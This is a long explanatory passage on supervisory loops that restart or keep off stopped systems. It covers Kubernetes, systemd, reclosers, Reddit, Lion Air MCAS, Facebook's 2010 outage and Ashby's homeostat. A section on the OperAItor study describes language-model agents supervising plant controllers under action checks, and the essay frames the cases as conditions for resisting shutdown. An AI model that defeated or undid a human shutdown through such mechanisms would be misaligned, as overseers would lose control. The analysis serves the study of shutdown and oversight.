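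The controller counts Pods with a particular label. If a user changes the label on one Pod, that Pod keeps running, but the controller creates a replacement because its count has dropped. Engineers use this to take a misbehaving Pod out of service and examine it. If a user starts two more Pods with the matching label, the count rises from three to five and the controller immediately terminates two, even if all five are healthy. In Kubernetes' own example, it terminates the two new Pods.

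Each deletion is a disturbance only to the level above:

| What the user deletes | The loop that gets an error | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A Pod | ReplicaSet controller | It creates another Pod |
| The ReplicaSet | Deployment controller | It creates another ReplicaSet, which leads to new Pods |
| The Deployment | None, by default | Kubernetes deletes the ReplicaSet and the Pods too |
| The Deployment, when a further loop keeps a copy of the record | The further loop | It recreates the Deployment |

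Deleting the Deployment is final by default because no remaining record specifies that three Pods should exist. Each record lists the record that owns it, and Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* explains that deleting an owner normally deletes everything it owns. Kubernetes would have replaced a lost Pod while the Deployment existed, but now it deletes all three.

The further loop in the last row can be Argo CD, which compares the cluster with definitions stored in Git, a system for keeping versions of files. A Deployment that is defined in Git but missing from the cluster is then a deviation. But according to Argo CD's documentation, changes in the running cluster do not trigger a correction unless an administrator switches on an option called self-heal. Even then, somebody can keep the Deployment deleted by also removing its definition from Git.

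A user can also remove the supervision and leave the program running. For example, Kubernetes can delete a ReplicaSet without deleting its Pods. If no Deployment manages that ReplicaSet, the Pods keep running, but nothing replaces them if they stop. A new ReplicaSet that selects the same label will adopt the Pods and replace any that stop.

### Programs that run without working

Counting Pods doesn't show whether the program inside each one is working. Kubernetes checks this with liveness probes, in which the kubelet, a supervising program on each computer, regularly requests a heartbeat from the program. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* gives the defaults as one probe every 10 seconds and a restart after three failures in a row, the same timing as in the heated room.

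Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* includes an exercise with a program that creates a file, deletes it after 30 seconds and then sleeps for ten minutes. The kubelet checks for the file every five seconds. After three checks fail to find the file, the kubelet kills and restarts the program, even though the program has not crashed and would have gone on sleeping.

The Kubernetes documentation warns that badly designed probes can cause cascading failures. When a program under heavy load answers a probe too slowly, the kubelet restarts it. The remaining copies then have to take over its work, which slows them too.

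Kubernetes reacts much more slowly when a whole computer stops responding. By default, each computer renews a heartbeat record every 10 seconds, and according to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, the cluster marks a computer's condition as unknown after 50 seconds without contact. Kubernetes then waits another five minutes before it starts to evict the Pods so that replacements can run elsewhere. If the room's controller were one of those Pods and took 30 seconds to start on another computer, the room would cool by about 0.75 K before control resumed.

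LearnKube gives two reasons for the delay. A brief network fault can cut off a healthy computer, and moving dozens of programs would do more harm than the fault. A computer that is cut off may also still be writing to a disk, and connecting that disk to a second computer could corrupt the data. If the lost Pods used such disks, Kubernetes may wait another six minutes.

### Two ways to stop the same program

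A user who wants to stop all three Pods can change the number in the record from three to zero. The ReplicaSet controller then has three Pods too many and deletes them. If somebody starts another Pod with the matching label, the controller terminates that one too. The supervisory loop applies the same rule as when it counteracted the deletion of one Pod, but because its reference value is now zero, it enforces the shutdown of all of them.

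In the room, this means setting *r*<sub>s</sub> to 0. If the controller is still sending heartbeats, the device's error is −1, and a device that can stop the controller as well as start it will stop it. If somebody instead switches off the controller and leaves *r*<sub>s</sub> at 1, the device turns it back on within a minute. Operators who stop a program without also changing its supervisor's setting may find that the supervisor restarts it, as Reddit's engineers did in a 2016 outage.

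systemd, the program that starts and supervises background services on most Linux computers, shows how much depends on the route. An administrator can stop a service with the command `systemctl stop`. By default, this makes systemd send the service a signal called SIGTERM, the usual request to finish. The administrator could also send SIGTERM to the service directly. The service receives the same signal and ends in the same way, but systemd may respond differently. systemd's manual gives these outcomes for four of its restart settings:

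| How the service ends | `no` (default) | `on-watchdog` | `on-failure` | `always` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `systemctl stop` | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off |
| SIGTERM sent directly | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off | Restarts |
| SIGKILL sent directly, which ends it at once | Stays off | Stays off | Restarts | Restarts |
| It hangs and misses its heartbeat deadline | Stays off | Restarts | Restarts | Restarts |

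In the last row, systemd first terminates the hung service. An administrator has to enable this heartbeat check separately.

Even with the setting `always`, systemd does not restart a service that somebody stops through systemd. If the service doesn't end within a set time after the request, systemd kills it. With `on-failure`, which the manual recommends for long-running services, systemd also leaves the service off after a direct SIGTERM, because it counts that as a clean exit. So the supervisor classifies how the service ended, and its designers decided which endings count as errors.

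systemd's persistence has a limit, much as a heater has limited authority. It normally waits a tenth of a second before a restart, and an administrator can make the delay grow with each attempt. There is also a cap on how often a service may start. Flavio Copes' *Reliability and resources* demonstrates it with a service that always fails and a cap of five starts in 60 seconds. After five attempts systemd gives up, and it refuses even a manual start until somebody clears the limit. Under the same cap, somebody who keeps killing a healthy service should win on the sixth attempt within a minute.

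### Machines that stay off

A machine can come back on without a supervisory loop having counteracted its shutdown. Suppose a power cut stops the heating in the room while the heater's switch is on. When the electricity company restores the supply, the heating comes back on because the switch is still on.

This would be dangerous with a circular saw, because the saw could start while somebody was touching the blade. Controllers for large electric motors therefore normally include a no-volt release, a circuit breaker that opens when the supply fails and stays open when the supply returns. Somebody has to reset it before the motor can start. In the notation used for the room, a power failure sets *s* to 0 and only a person can set it back to 1.

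A no-volt release and an automatic restart device both detect a loss of power, but the no-volt release keeps the machine off after power returns. A supervisor that restored the supply would not start the motor unless it could also reset the breaker. Designers therefore have to decide whether a machine should restart automatically after a shutdown, and for a saw the safe choice is that it should not.

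### AI agents above eight conventional controllers

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested more flexible supervisors. They simulated an acetone plant in which eight proportional-integral controllers regulate temperatures, pressures and liquid levels. Agents built on language models supervise these controllers. The agents can perform some of a human operator's tasks, namely changing setpoints and the production rate, starting spare pumps and operating certain auxiliary equipment. They cannot retune the controllers or bypass the plant's safety interlocks, which cut off heating or feed when a measurement crosses a danger limit.

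A statistical monitor tracks 34 plant measurements and the outputs of the eight controllers, and compares them with 3,040 samples of normal operation. It confirms a fault when three samples in a row, taken half a minute apart, fall outside the normal pattern. Including the controllers' outputs helps the monitor detect faults that feedback conceals, such as the heater at half strength. The controllers send no heartbeats, and the study never switches one off.

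The agents can, however, return an interrupted loop to service by restoring *s*. For example, the controller for the liquid level in one of the plant's drums acts through a pump that draws off the product. If the pump fails, the controller keeps computing, but its output no longer reaches the drum, just as when somebody cuts the wire to the heater. When an agent starts the spare pump, the loop works again. Agents can also request resets of certain interlocks. Like a no-volt release, an interlock stays engaged until somebody requests a reset, and the request succeeds only after the dangerous measurement has returned to a safe range.

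Without agents, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended with the plant shut down. Vyas and Mercangöz tested four small language models as agents, each with no check on its proposed actions and with four kinds of check. For three of the models, the unchecked versions had seven shutdowns in the main comparison and the checked versions had between five and eight, so the checks made little difference.

The fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 shutdowns without checks. When a second call to the same model reviewed its proposals, it had 15. With a fixed set of rules for evidence, authority and procedure, it had seven. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unchecked version did nothing, while the version with rules started the spare within two and a half minutes. The version with rules also changed the planning and the feedback on rejected proposals, so the improvement can't be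 attributed to the rules alone. Each combination ran only once per scenario.

In many of the other rescues, the agents lowered production or moved a setpoint instead of restoring a loop. This kept the plant away from the limits at which the interlocks would stop it. Such changes prevent a shutdown rather than reverse one, and in the study a plant stop ended the run.

The agents could not correct some faults. In four scenarios the plant's condenser lost most of its cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. In another scenario, a drum was leaking and an unchecked agent lowered the setpoint for its level. The controller then drew off more liquid, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

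The study also doesn't show whether the agents would act in time, because the simulated plant was paused while they decided. Average decision times ranged from 8 to 405 seconds, depending on the model and the check. When the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column fails, the plant shuts down 6.9 minutes later. A decision that took 405 seconds would leave only nine seconds before the shutdown, even if it began the moment the pump failed.

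## What has happened when people tried to stop real control loops?

On 11 August 2016, engineers at the discussion site Reddit switched off a control loop before maintenance. Another program switched it back on, and the site went down for about 90 minutes. In Australia in 2009, a device on a power line restored the current three times after a wire had broken, and 119 people died in the fire that followed. Pilots of a Lion Air jet disconnected an automatic trim system in 2018, and Facebook's engineers turned off a faulty configuration check in 2010. No program or device is known to have switched either one back on.

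Investigators wrote about these four cases because something had gone badly wrong. People rarely publish reports on loops that stay off after being switched off, so these cases don't show how often a stopped loop starts again, though they can show that a mechanism exists and which of its parts mattered. Estimating the rate would require counting uneventful shutdowns too, or stopping loops on purpose and recording the results.

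### Reddit's autoscaler

An autoscaler is a program that adds and removes servers as demand changes. Williams describes Reddit's autoscaler in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*. The load balancers, which distribute requests among the servers, report how busy the servers are, and the autoscaler adjusts the number of servers Reddit rents from Amazon accordingly. Night-time traffic is about half the daytime level, so the autoscaler routinely shuts servers down.

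BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an incident summary that quotes Reddit's own announcement, gives the sequence:

1. Engineers prepared to upgrade ZooKeeper, a system that stores information for other programs. The autoscaler relied on ZooKeeper to know which servers were healthy, so they first switched the autoscaler off by editing its configuration by hand.
2. During the upgrade, a package manager, which keeps the software on the servers in its recorded state, detected the manual edit and reverted it.
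3. The autoscaler started again and read the partly migrated ZooKeeper data.
4. Within 16 seconds it terminated many of the servers that ran the website, along with caching servers, which hold ready-made copies of frequently used data.

Engineers needed about an hour and a half to bring the site back. It then ran slowly for roughly another hour and a half while the caches refilled. Educative's *Outage Amplification* gives the same durations.

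Reddit's announcement and O'Reilly's *Governor*, an excerpt from a book on software operations, both identify the autoscaler as the part that restarted. The Register (2016) wrongly reported that Reddit had turned off ZooKeeper and that the package manager had switched it back on. That error hides the mechanism, because ZooKeeper stores data and does not terminate servers.

The package manager caused this, not the autoscaler, which was off. The package manager met all five conditions for counteracting a shutdown. It detected one consequence of the shutdown, the edited setting, and its record still specified that the autoscaler should be on. It could restore the setting, it did so before the engineers had finished, and switching off the autoscaler did not affect it.

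However, the package manager's controlled variable was the configuration. If the autoscaler had crashed with its settings intact, a program that only compares settings would have had no error to correct.

Once it was running again, the autoscaler acted on a measurement that no longer matched the servers, like the heating loop with a faulty thermometer. It was able to remove nearly all of the servers, according to O'Reilly. Bringing the site back took more than 300 times as long as taking it down. A limit on how many servers the autoscaler could terminate per minute would have given the engineers a chance to notice the problem, though it would not have kept the autoscaler off.

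### Reclosers on power lines

The package manager reversed a decision people had made. Electricity companies also install equipment that reverses shutdowns made by other equipment or by itself. An automatic recloser is a circuit breaker that opens when a power line has a fault and then closes again by itself.

*Electricity-caused fire*, a chapter from the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's inquiry into the Australian fires of 7 February 2009, explains how a recloser works. When a branch blows against a wire and the current rises sharply, the recloser breaks the circuit, waits for a set time and reconnects the line. If the branch has gone, the recloser stays closed and the supply continues; otherwise it opens again. It commonly tries to reconnect the line up to three times before it locks out, and the line then stays dead until somebody restores it by hand.

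About 70 to 75% of faults on a distribution network are transient, such as a branch that blows away. A recloser clears them within seconds. With an ordinary fuse, a crew has to drive out, replace the fuse and patrol the line, which takes one to three hours.

A recloser treats a dead power line as an error and tries to re-energize it, up to a fixed number of times, much as systemd restarts a failed service up to a set limit. The no-volt release on a circular saw does the opposite, keeping the saw off when power returns. The recloser supervises a power line rather than another feedback loop, but the problem of deciding when to restart is the same.

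#### The fire at Kilmore East

The recloser can test whether a fault has cleared only by switching the power back on. If a broken wire is lying near dry grass, this can start a fire.

At Kilmore East on 7 February 2009, a wire that was probably 43 years old broke on a rural power line serving about 20 customers. The recloser reconnected the line three times. The initial fault and the three reconnections caused four bursts of arcing, which ejected plasma at 5,000 °C for a total of 3.6 seconds. Without reclosing, the arcing would have lasted 0.2 seconds. According to expert evidence to the Royal Commission, the fire probably would not have started if reclosing had been disabled.

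Most of the extra time probably came from the last two attempts. The company that ran the line generally set such reclosers to make two fast trips, then two slower ones. If the fast trips took 0.2 seconds each, the slow ones account for the remaining 3.2 seconds. Slow trips allow time for a fuse closer to the fault to blow, so that fewer customers lose power.

Reclosers are also less useful on days when fires spread easily. Usually at least 70% of outages are transient, so reclosing would help in those and re-energize a damaged line in at most 30%. On 7 February, only 85 of the 264 outages (32%) on the company's three-phase lines with reclosers were transient, so reclosing would have re-energized a damaged line in the other 68%.

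#### What the Royal Commission recommended

Electricity companies in Victoria had been disabling some reclosers on high-risk days for at least 20 years, but their policies differed greatly. One of the two main companies left reclosing on throughout its network of single-wire rural lines, the type that failed at Kilmore East, because faults on those lines had low energy. The Royal Commission noted that the companies had financial incentives to keep the supply reliable, and it did not want to leave the decision about disabling reclosers to them alone.

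The Royal Commission recommended different limits for two kinds of power line because their reclosers were adjusted in different ways. On single-wire lines, it recommended that the companies disable reclosing for the six weeks of greatest risk in every fire season. Most reclosers there were hydraulic devices that a worker had to adjust on site, and there were more than 1,000 of them, too many to visit before each dangerous day. On the larger 22,000-volt lines, operators could change most settings remotely, so the Commission recommended a limit of one reclosing attempt on days of total fire ban.

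With reclosing disabled, the line stays live until a fault occurs, and then the recloser cuts the power and leaves it off, as a fuse would. Even limiting the recloser to one attempt would at least halve the energy released in a permanent fault, and that attempt would still clear most transient faults. The World Energy Council (2019) later reported that the state government was introducing reclosers with tighter limits for days of extreme fire danger.

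### Two Lion Air crews and one trim system

A pilot who wants to stop an automatic system can either counteract it or disconnect it. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, documents two crews who flew the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on consecutive days in October 2018. The first crew disconnected the system and landed safely, while the second kept counteracting it until the aircraft crashed.

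The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX. An electric motor tilts the horizontal stabilizer at its tail so that the pilots do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. This adjustment is called trim. A software function named MCAS can run the same motor. In manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS trims the nose down when a sensor indicates that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On both days it used the left one, which read about 21 degrees too high.

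Pilots can stop or reverse an MCAS command by running the motor from switches on the control wheel, but this also resets MCAS. If the sensor still reads too high five seconds after the reset, MCAS issues another nose-down command of up to 2.5 degrees. A full command takes a little over nine seconds at the normal rate of 0.27 degrees per second. Two full commands in a row without correction are enough to reach the nose-down limit.

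#### The crew that disconnected the motor

On 28 October the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. The captain gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were reliable. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and after three automatic nose-down movements the first officer found the column too heavy to hold back. The captain then used two cutout switches to remove power from the trim motor. The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem.

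A few minutes later the captain turned the switches back to normal, and the nose-down trimming resumed almost immediately. The captain switched the motor off again, and the crew trimmed the aircraft with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight.

The flight recorder shows an automatic nose-down command after each cutout, but no movement of the stabilizer. The computer was still running and receiving the faulty reading, as the heating controller does when somebody cuts the wire to the heater, but it could not move the cutout switches. Only the crew reconnected the motor, once in the air and once after landing. The captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches, so the next crew took over an aircraft with the motor connected and no record that anybody had disconnected it.

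#### The crew that kept trimming

The next morning the aircraft left Jakarta with 189 people on board. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. This continued for about six and a half minutes, with an automatic command every 15 seconds on average.

For most of that time, the captain successfully countered MCAS. In one exchange, MCAS ran the motor for six seconds and lowered the trim to 4.67 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. The captain then trimmed nose-up for eight seconds, which raised it to 6.27. The aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

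Then the captain asked the first officer to take over, without describing how much trimming the aircraft needed. Over about the next 50 seconds, the automatic system trimmed nose-down for a total of 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for a total of 10. The trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force but could not stop the descent, and everyone on board died.

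Trimming against MCAS moved the stabilizer but left MCAS connected, with *s* still at 1. It was like cooling a heated room with an air conditioner, which has to match the heater for as long as the heater runs. Moving the cutout switches would have set *s* to 0. Each nose-up input also reset MCAS, which allowed it to issue further commands. KNKT lists three ways to end this cycle: no longer using the electric trim, using it for long enough to restore the trim completely, or disconnecting the motor and turning the wheel by hand.

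The five-second reset is the closest this case comes to resistance to shutdown. MCAS stops when the pilot uses the switches on the control wheel, then becomes active again after the delay. But the delay is fixed, and the reset only undoes interruptions made with those switches. After the captain of the first flight cut out the motor, any further MCAS commands had no effect.

#### Why the second crew did not disconnect it

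Neither Boeing's manuals nor the crew's training covered MCAS. The procedure that calls for the cutout switches is for a stabilizer that moves continuously, but this one moved, stopped and moved again. A warning device that shook the captain's control column throughout the flight may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

Boeing had also removed one of the usual ways to interrupt automatic trim. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops nose-down trimming. MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS is active. The change made MCAS harder to stop but gave it no information about being stopped. During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim each one out. Boeing reasoned that pilots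 could use the cutout switches but would not need to, and KNKT rejects that reasoning.

But disconnecting a loop does not undo what it has already done. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX also crashed after a similar sensor fault in March 2019. Its recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands but only three stabilizer movements. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarizes, the crew had used the cutout switches but then found that the manual trim was not working.

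### Facebook's configuration check

On 23 September 2010, Facebook, which had more than 500 million users, was down for about two and a half hours. The outage lasted from about 1:30 to 4 p.m. on the US east coast, according to eWeek's *Facebook Outage Triggered by Database Software Error*. In an explanation published the same day, Facebook (2010) called it the site's worst outage in over four years.

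The cause was an automated check on configuration values, the settings for the site's programs. Facebook kept a permanent copy of each value in databases and a faster temporary copy in a cache. When a program found an invalid value in the cache, it fetched a fresh one from the databases. This is a feedback loop, and it works when only the cached copy is wrong.

That day, somebody at Facebook changed the permanent copy of a setting to a value that the check classed as invalid. Every program that used the setting tried to correct it by fetching the same invalid value, so the error remained. Hundreds of thousands of queries a second overwhelmed the databases. When a query failed, the program treated the failure as another invalid value and deleted the cached copy, which led to more queries. The corrections were increasing the error, which is positive feedback, and they continued after engineers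 had repaired the permanent copy.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the repair was not enough. Suppose the databases can answer 50,000 queries a second and receive 20,000 new ones a second in normal use. Each failed query leads to two more in the following second. If *q* is the number of queries in a given second, then the next second brings

$$q_{\text{next}} = 20{,}000 + 2\,\max(0,\; q - 50{,}000)$$

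A burst of more than 80,000 queries in one second causes a larger overload in the next, even though every value in the databases is correct. For example, a burst of 90,000 leads to 100,000, then 120,000, then 160,000. Smaller bursts die out, so 70,000 queries are followed by 60,000, 40,000 and then the normal 20,000.

To break the cycle, Facebook's engineers stopped all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the whole site. After the databases recovered, the engineers let users back gradually. In the model, stopping traffic reduces *q* to zero, but if all users returned at once while the cache was empty, they could cause more than 80,000 queries in the first second and start the cycle again.

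The engineers then turned off the correcting system while they looked for a better design. Facebook's account covers only the first hours, but the shutdown held for at least that long, and the account describes no program that turned the system back on. The cycle had been hard to end because failed queries kept producing new ones, and nothing in the system measured whether the check was running.

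Reddit had a similar failure in early 2016, some months before the autoscaler outage. A news event produced a discussion thread so busy that it slowed comment processing, and Williams recounts that engineers gave the thread its own queue. New replies then overtook older comments still waiting in the old queue, so some arrived before the comments they answered. A repair routine requested a rebuild of the thread whenever a page detected such an inconsistency, and these requests filled the memory of the system that passed messages between programs. Engineers had to restart that system and lose the messages in it. Reddit has since limited the size of such queues.

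The software hosting service GitHub describes a milder version in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. Errors caused users' programs to retry their requests, and engineers had to curb the retries before they could safely restore traffic.

### Comparing the cases with the five conditions

The autoscaler and the power line came back without human help, while the trim motor and the configuration check did not:

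| What stopped | What registered the stop | What restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's autoscaler | The package manager, through the edited setting | The package manager |
| The power line at Kilmore East | The recloser, which had broken the circuit | The recloser, three times |
| The trim motor on the first Lion Air flight | No other automatic system | The crew |
| Facebook's configuration check | Nothing that Facebook describes | Nothing that Facebook describes |

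The Lion Air case shows that surviving whatever stops a loop and being able to resist it are separate conditions. The flight computer met the first, since it kept its power, program and sensor reading after the cutout, but it had no rule for responding to the position of the cutout switches and no means of moving them.

In the two cases where the system came back, changing the reference value would have been the easiest way to prevent it. Reddit's engineers could have edited the package manager's record before they edited the setting. The Royal Commission's recommendation does the same for reclosers by leaving the device in place and changing how often it should reconnect a faulty line. Both changes have to come before the shutdown, because the package manager acted while the engineers were still working, and a recloser can go through all its attempts before anybody knows that a wire is down.

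Neither the package manager nor the recloser had information about why the shutdown had occurred. The package manager did not detect the ZooKeeper upgrade, and the recloser could detect a wire on the ground only by sending current through it. Restoring everything regardless of the reason is a sensible rule if most stops are accidental or brief, as they are on a power line in an ordinary year. The rule became dangerous on 7 February 2009 because most of the faults that day were permanent.

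## If the controlled quantity recovers, has the lost loop been defended?

Reddit's autoscaler and the Kilmore East power line both came back on. A system can also permanently lose a loop and still bring the controlled variable back to normal, which can look the same from outside. In substitution, other loops take over the task. In reorganization, the remaining parts change their connections until the system can do the task again. In restoration, by contrast, something restarts or rebuilds the lost loop itself.

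Substitution would occur if the heated room had a second heater with its own thermostat. Suppose this heater delivers 900 W for each kelvin the room is below 19 °C, so it normally stays off. If somebody disconnects the main heater, the room cools and settles at 17.1 °C. Opening the window then lowers the temperature by another 0.5 K, the same drop as when the main loop was running. The main heater is still disconnected, and the second heater does nothing to reconnect it, but a visitor with only a thermometer might conclude that the original loop was still working and somebody had turned it down.

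Removing the suspected cause of a recovery as well can show whether it was responsible. Without the second heater, the room cools to 0 °C, so the main loop contributed nothing to the recovery.

### Blood pressure without its reflex

Mammals have a fast feedback loop for blood pressure, called the baroreceptor reflex. Stretch sensors in the aorta and in the carotid arteries of the neck send more nerve impulses when the pressure rises. The brainstem responds by slowing the heart and relaxing the blood vessels, which lowers the pressure. When the pressure falls, the sensors send fewer impulses and the brainstem does the opposite.

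Cowley, Liard and Guyton (1973) cut the nerves from these sensors in dogs and recorded the animals' blood pressure around the clock. In an intact dog, the pressure stayed between about 85 and 115 mmHg for most of the day. Several weeks after the operation, the average was only slightly higher, but the pressure often fell to about 50 mmHg or rose above 160. In a passage quoted in *Neurocardiology*, they concluded that the reflex mainly limits variations in pressure and does not set its long-term level.

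According to *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure*, other experiments of this kind also produced larger swings in pressure, while the average rose for only a few days. The early rise makes sense because few nerve impulses normally mean low pressure, and a cut nerve carries none. The brainstem therefore raises the pressure, much as a heating controller overheats a room when its thermometer reads too low. But the nerves were still cut when the average fell again, so something other than their signals must have lowered it.

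Guyton attributed the recovery to the kidneys, which excrete more salt and water when blood pressure is high. This reduces blood volume and lowers the pressure. The volume keeps falling for as long as the pressure is too high, so this loop works like integral action. It can correct the average pressure over days, but it is too slow to replace the reflex when the pressure changes within seconds. In *The role of arterial baroreceptors in the regulation of arterial pressure*, McRitchie, Vatner and colleagues injected conscious dogs with drugs that raise or lower blood pressure. The peak change in pressure was two to four times as large in dogs without the reflex.

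The kidneys compensate for the missing reflex but do not repair its nerves. Guyton's account implies that average pressure would drift with the animal's intake of salt and water if the kidneys also stopped responding to pressure.

#### Did the kidneys do it alone?

Later experiments complicate this explanation. *Neurocardiology* describes work by Krieger and colleagues, who found a lasting rise in average pressure in rats after the operation. It also warns that cutting the nerves may itself cause changes in the brain. If so, some of the recovery in other animals could be due to the brain reorganizing.

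Thrasher used a different method that left part of the reflex working. He cut the nerves from the aorta and from one carotid artery in dogs, then restricted blood flow to the other carotid artery, which exposed the remaining sensors to low pressure. The dogs' blood pressure rose by 22 mmHg and stayed high. So the reflex can affect the long-term average while it is running, even if the average recovers without it. A good recovery after a loop is removed therefore doesn't prove that the loop had no influence before.

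Another mechanism may also substitute for part of the fast response. *On the regulation of arterial blood pressure by an intracranial baroreceptor mechanism* describes experiments that used a drug to lower animals' blood pressure to about 45 mmHg, before and after cutting the nerves from the pressure sensors in the arteries, heart and lungs. Before the nerves were cut, the activity of the nerves to the kidneys rose by an average of 46% and the heart rate by 29 beats per minute. Afterwards, the increases were 38% and 23 beats per minute, not statistically different from before. The paper proposes that other sensors inside the skull detect the fall in pressure, but the groups were small: six animals for the nerve recordings and 11 for the heart rate.

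### The heart's backup pacemakers

The heart has substitutes for the cells that set its rhythm. Its dominant pacemaker, the sinoatrial node, normally fires 60 to 100 times a minute in a resting adult. Cells near the junction between the upper and lower chambers can fire about 40 to 60 times a minute on their own, and cells in the lower chambers about 20 to 40 times.

Each pacemaker cell builds up an electrical charge and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The sinoatrial node fires fastest, and its impulses normally trigger the slower cells before they can fire by themselves. If the node stops firing, the slower cells reach the threshold on their own and the heart keeps beating. The changeover can take several seconds, because cells that have been driven at a high rate are slow to start firing on their own, and a person may faint in the meantime.

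A regular signal keeps resetting both a watchdog timer and a backup pacemaker in the heart. When the signal stops, a watchdog restarts the program that should have sent it. A backup pacemaker instead produces the heartbeat itself and leaves the sinoatrial node inactive, so the heart stops if the backups also fail.

### A machine that changes its own connections

The second heater, the kidneys and the backup pacemakers were all in place before the loss. Reorganization requires no ready-made substitute. The classic demonstration is the homeostat, an electrical machine that Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, built to test a theory of how animals adapt. It has four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and it works like this:

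1. When a magnet turns away from its central position, its unit sends a current to the other three units. The current is proportional to the angle.
2. In each receiving unit, one setting determines the direction in which the current pushes the magnet, and another determines how strongly. The magnet turns according to the sum of the pushes it receives.
3. With suitable settings, the pushes bring all four magnets back to the centre. This is the fast loop.
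4. With unsuitable settings, the magnets move away from the centre faster and faster. When a magnet has turned by about 45 degrees, it closes a relay.
5. The relay makes a rotary switch in that unit step to its next position, which changes the settings. This is the slow loop.
6. The switch keeps stepping at regular intervals until the magnet is back within its limit.

Each switch has 25 positions, so the four have 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the settings from a published table of random numbers. The machine moves on from every setting that lets a magnet pass the limit and stays at the first one that doesn't, without calculating which setting would help. Ashby called a system with this property ultrastable. His later definition, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, describes the second feedback as intermittent and much slower than the first.

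#### What happened when the operator reversed a connection

In the simplest experiment, Ashby connected one unit's output back to its own input. At first the magnet returned to the centre whenever he pushed it aside. He then reversed the connection, so the current pushed the magnet further in the direction it had already moved. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to be stable.

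Ashby then reversed the connection a second time, returning it to its original state. The magnet ran away again. The switch stepped through three unsuitable settings before the fourth brought the magnet back.

The motion of the magnet can be written in simplified form as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p\,q\,x$$

where *x* is the magnet's angle, *p* is +1 or −1 depending on the operator's connection, and *q* is the setting on the switch. The magnet returns to the centre if *pq* is negative and runs away if it is positive. At the start, *p* might be +1 and *q* negative. Reversing the connection makes *p* negative, so the slow loop has to find a positive *q*. If half the settings have the right sign and their order is random, this takes two attempts on average.

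The slow loop never changes *p*, so the connection the operator reversed stays reversed, and the machine regains its stability by changing *q*. This is why undoing the reversal made the magnet run away again. If the machine had restored the original connection itself, Ashby would have had nothing to undo.

He got a similar result when he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only together. The machine became unstable and searched until it found settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again.

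In another experiment, with two units, Ashby reversed the effect of the first unit on the second. The switch compensated when it reached a setting that reversed the effect of the second on the first, which made the feedback around the circuit negative again.

#### A thermostat with a reversed connection

Ashby asked what sort of thermostat, if assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts to become stable. For example, suppose somebody reverses the response of the heated room's proportional controller, so that it reduces the heater's power by 900 W for each kelvin the room is too cold. If a brief draught cools the room by 0.1 K, the error grows. The heater is off after about 65 minutes, and the room is at 15 °C after 93 minutes.

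An ordinary controller would let the room cool to 0 °C. But suppose a slow loop reverses the controller's response whenever the room is colder than 15 °C or warmer than 25 °C, and waits ten minutes between changes. When the room cools to 15 °C, the loop reverses the response, the heater comes on at full power, and the room is back at 19 °C about half an hour later.

If somebody disconnects the heater instead, the room reaches 15 °C after 48 minutes and the slow loop reverses the controller's response. It then reverses the response again every ten minutes. This doesn't help, because neither setting reconnects the heater.

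The slow loop thus responds to some of the consequences of losing the fast loop, and it can correct them only if one of its settings provides a working connection. The homeostat had many more connections to try. *Mortal Computation* (2023) reports that the homeostat could adapt to a cut wire because its stepping switch could substitute a different circuit. But if someone cut the wires that make the switches step, the machine would keep its present settings, and the next reversed connection could leave its magnets permanently unstable.

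Ashby compares the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot that is connected the wrong way round to the ailerons, the control surfaces for rolling. After a small disturbance, the automatic pilot increases the roll and keeps increasing it to the end. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but would then change its settings until one levelled the aircraft. Without its slow loop, the homeostat would behave like the ordinary automatic pilot.

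#### Variables and parameters

The difference between the two machines depends on Ashby's distinction between variables and parameters. A system is the set of variables an observer chooses to include, and anything else that affects them is a parameter. For a pendulum, the variables could be its angle and speed, and the length of the string would be a parameter. Pushing the pendulum changes the variables, but it still swings by the same rule. Lengthening the string from 40 to 60 cm changes the rule, so the pendulum swings differently from every starting position.

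In the room, an ordinary loop corrects changes in the temperature, a variable, but not in the switch state *s*, a parameter. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) describes an ultrastable system as a regulator that handles frequent small impulses to its variables and can reorganize itself after occasional step changes in its parameters. It can reorganize without returning the changed parameter to its old value, as the operator's reversed connection showed.

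Whether the lost loop has been defended depends largely on where an observer draws the system's boundary, as with the heating loop and its room. Di Paolo notes that one can also describe an ultrastable system as a single complex regulator, for which a reversed connection is another kind of disturbance.

### Crossed muscles and crossed nerves

Ashby thought that animals adapt in the same way as the homeostat, and he cited surgical experiments as support. In one, Marina detached the muscle that turns a monkey's eye inwards and the one that turns it outwards, and reattached each in the other's place. A command to turn the eye outwards should now have turned it inwards. But after the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together.

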